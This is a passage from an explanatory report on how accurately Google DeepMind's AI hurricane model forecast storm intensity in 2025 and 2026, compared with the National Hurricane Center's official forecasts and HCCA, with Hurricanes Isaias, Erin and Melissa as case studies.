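|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 10.6 | 11.9 | −3.6 | +0.2 |
| Eastern Pacific | 10.8 | 9.8 | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Both regions | 10.7 | 10.7 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Rapid intensification, both regions | 23.8 | 20.1 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

The model did better than the forecasters in the Atlantic, where Isaias formed, and worse in the eastern Pacific. Overall, they performed equally well. But the comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers used DeepMind forecasts that would have arrived too late for the NHC's deadline.

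The model's clearest weakness was that it tended to forecast storms that were too weak. Its forecasts were only 4 or 5 knots too low on average, but they were 23 knots too low during rapid intensification, slightly worse than the official forecast. Part of that 23-knot bias arises because the cases were chosen afterward, once the storms were known to have strengthened rapidly. Even a forecast that is right on average will be much too low in such cases. In the invented example above, the 88-knot forecast is right on average but 32 knots too low whenever the storm strengthens rapidly. Some of the human forecasters' bias has the same cause.

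The 3.7-knot gap between the model and the official forecast during rapid intensification is also uncertain, because rapid intensification is rare and one season provides few examples. The researchers estimated that another model in the same comparison had an average error of 20.9 knots in these cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 to 29.3.

The model was also among the best at forecasting intensity in other results from 2025. CIRA (2026) reported that the model's intensity forecasts beat most of the available models and blends in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, they were about as good as a simple average of intensity models, which is one of the NHC's best aids. Local 10 reported that the model beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at most forecast times, and Lowry called this "downright incredible" for a model without the fine detail of HAFS. During Hurricane Erin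 that August, DeepMind's model had the lowest intensity errors for the first three days, but HAFS was better after that.

The results in the *Nature* paper support the same conclusion but use an easier benchmark. Google DeepMind's summary gives an average three-day intensity error of about 11 knots for 2023 to 2025. It compares the model with HWRF, the predecessor of HAFS, and describes the gain over earlier models as more than a day of extra lead time. A model can beat an older physics-based hurricane model and still be less accurate than the NHC's blend, so Google's claim and Brennan's remark do not conflict.

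Chalumeau and Renard's results for 2025 look less favourable. They found that DeepMind's method underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while the European Centre's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data. But they measured the strongest wind on the model's weather grid, while the NHC uses the model's separate storm forecasts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the forecasters' figures for Isaias were.

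AI models without such storm forecasts are far worse at predicting strength. In Allen and colleagues' comparison, the European Centre's AI model had an average intensity error of 28.9 knots worldwide, almost all of it from making storms too weak. A correction trained on the model's past errors reduced that to 10.8 knots, compared with 10.2 for DeepMind's model. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the correction in a few hours under one scientist's direction. Most of the error in AI intensity forecasts can therefore be removed with little work, although ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* cautions that the exact timing of the most extreme strengthening is still hard to predict.

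### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 mph, is the best-known case in the model's favour. Michigan Public reported that the model correctly predicted Melissa's path and Category 5 intensity. According to Google DeepMind, the model helped the NHC predict the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall in time to warn Jamaica.

Allen and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They looked at one set of forecasts for Melissa near Jamaica and found that every system predicted too weak a peak, though DeepMind's roughly followed the storm's development through its mature phase.

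Both accounts can be right. Category 5 starts at 137 knots and has no upper limit, and Melissa's winds reached about 160 knots. A forecast of 140 knots would have been in the correct category but about 20 knots too low. For people deciding whether to leave, the category was probably precise enough, since a storm of either strength would be catastrophic.

The model can forecast an extremely strong hurricane, as it did with Melissa, despite worries that AI models always smooth such storms away. But one storm is not enough to establish how often the model succeeds, and all the Category 5 cases in Allen and colleagues' comparison with the official forecast came from only two storms. The model also made large overestimates, including one of roughly 25 knots for Typhoon Fung-Wong, which peaked near 115 knots.

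### How Isaias fits the 2026 season

Franklin's figures for 2026, which WPLG published nearly a month before Isaias formed, make Brennan's remark less surprising. In those figures, the DeepMind model was as accurate as the official forecast on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than both. If two forecasts are equally accurate over a season, each should lose to the other in about half the storms. If the blended forecast for Isaias drew heavily on HCCA, as it did on Thursday morning, it used the season's best intensity aid.

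Those figures come mostly from the Pacific, where the official intensity forecast was already slightly better than the model's in 2025. WeatherNation counted ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific in 2026 and only one, Isaias, in the Atlantic. So the season adds almost no evidence about how well the model forecasts the strength of Atlantic hurricanes.

HCCA may have beaten the DeepMind model on Isaias partly by using that model's own forecast. In April, CIRA described work with the NHC to add the model to HCCA and to the simpler blends.

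Dan Brown similarly told AFP, in a story carried by eNCA, that DeepMind and HCCA were two of the best aids for both track and intensity. When discussing Isaias, he praised the AI models only for track. He and Brennan agree that DeepMind's model is useful for intensity, and neither described its forecast of Isaias's strength as a serious failure.

The model's short-range intensity forecasts still have room to improve. In the western Pacific in 2025, the satellite-aided system that Wang and Chen built had a lower average intensity error than DeepMind's storm forecasts at every range they tested, from 6 to 24 hours. In separate tests, the satellite images reduced the system's intensity errors at the longer of those ranges, so satellites may already provide some of the information missing from the DeepMind model's coarse grid.
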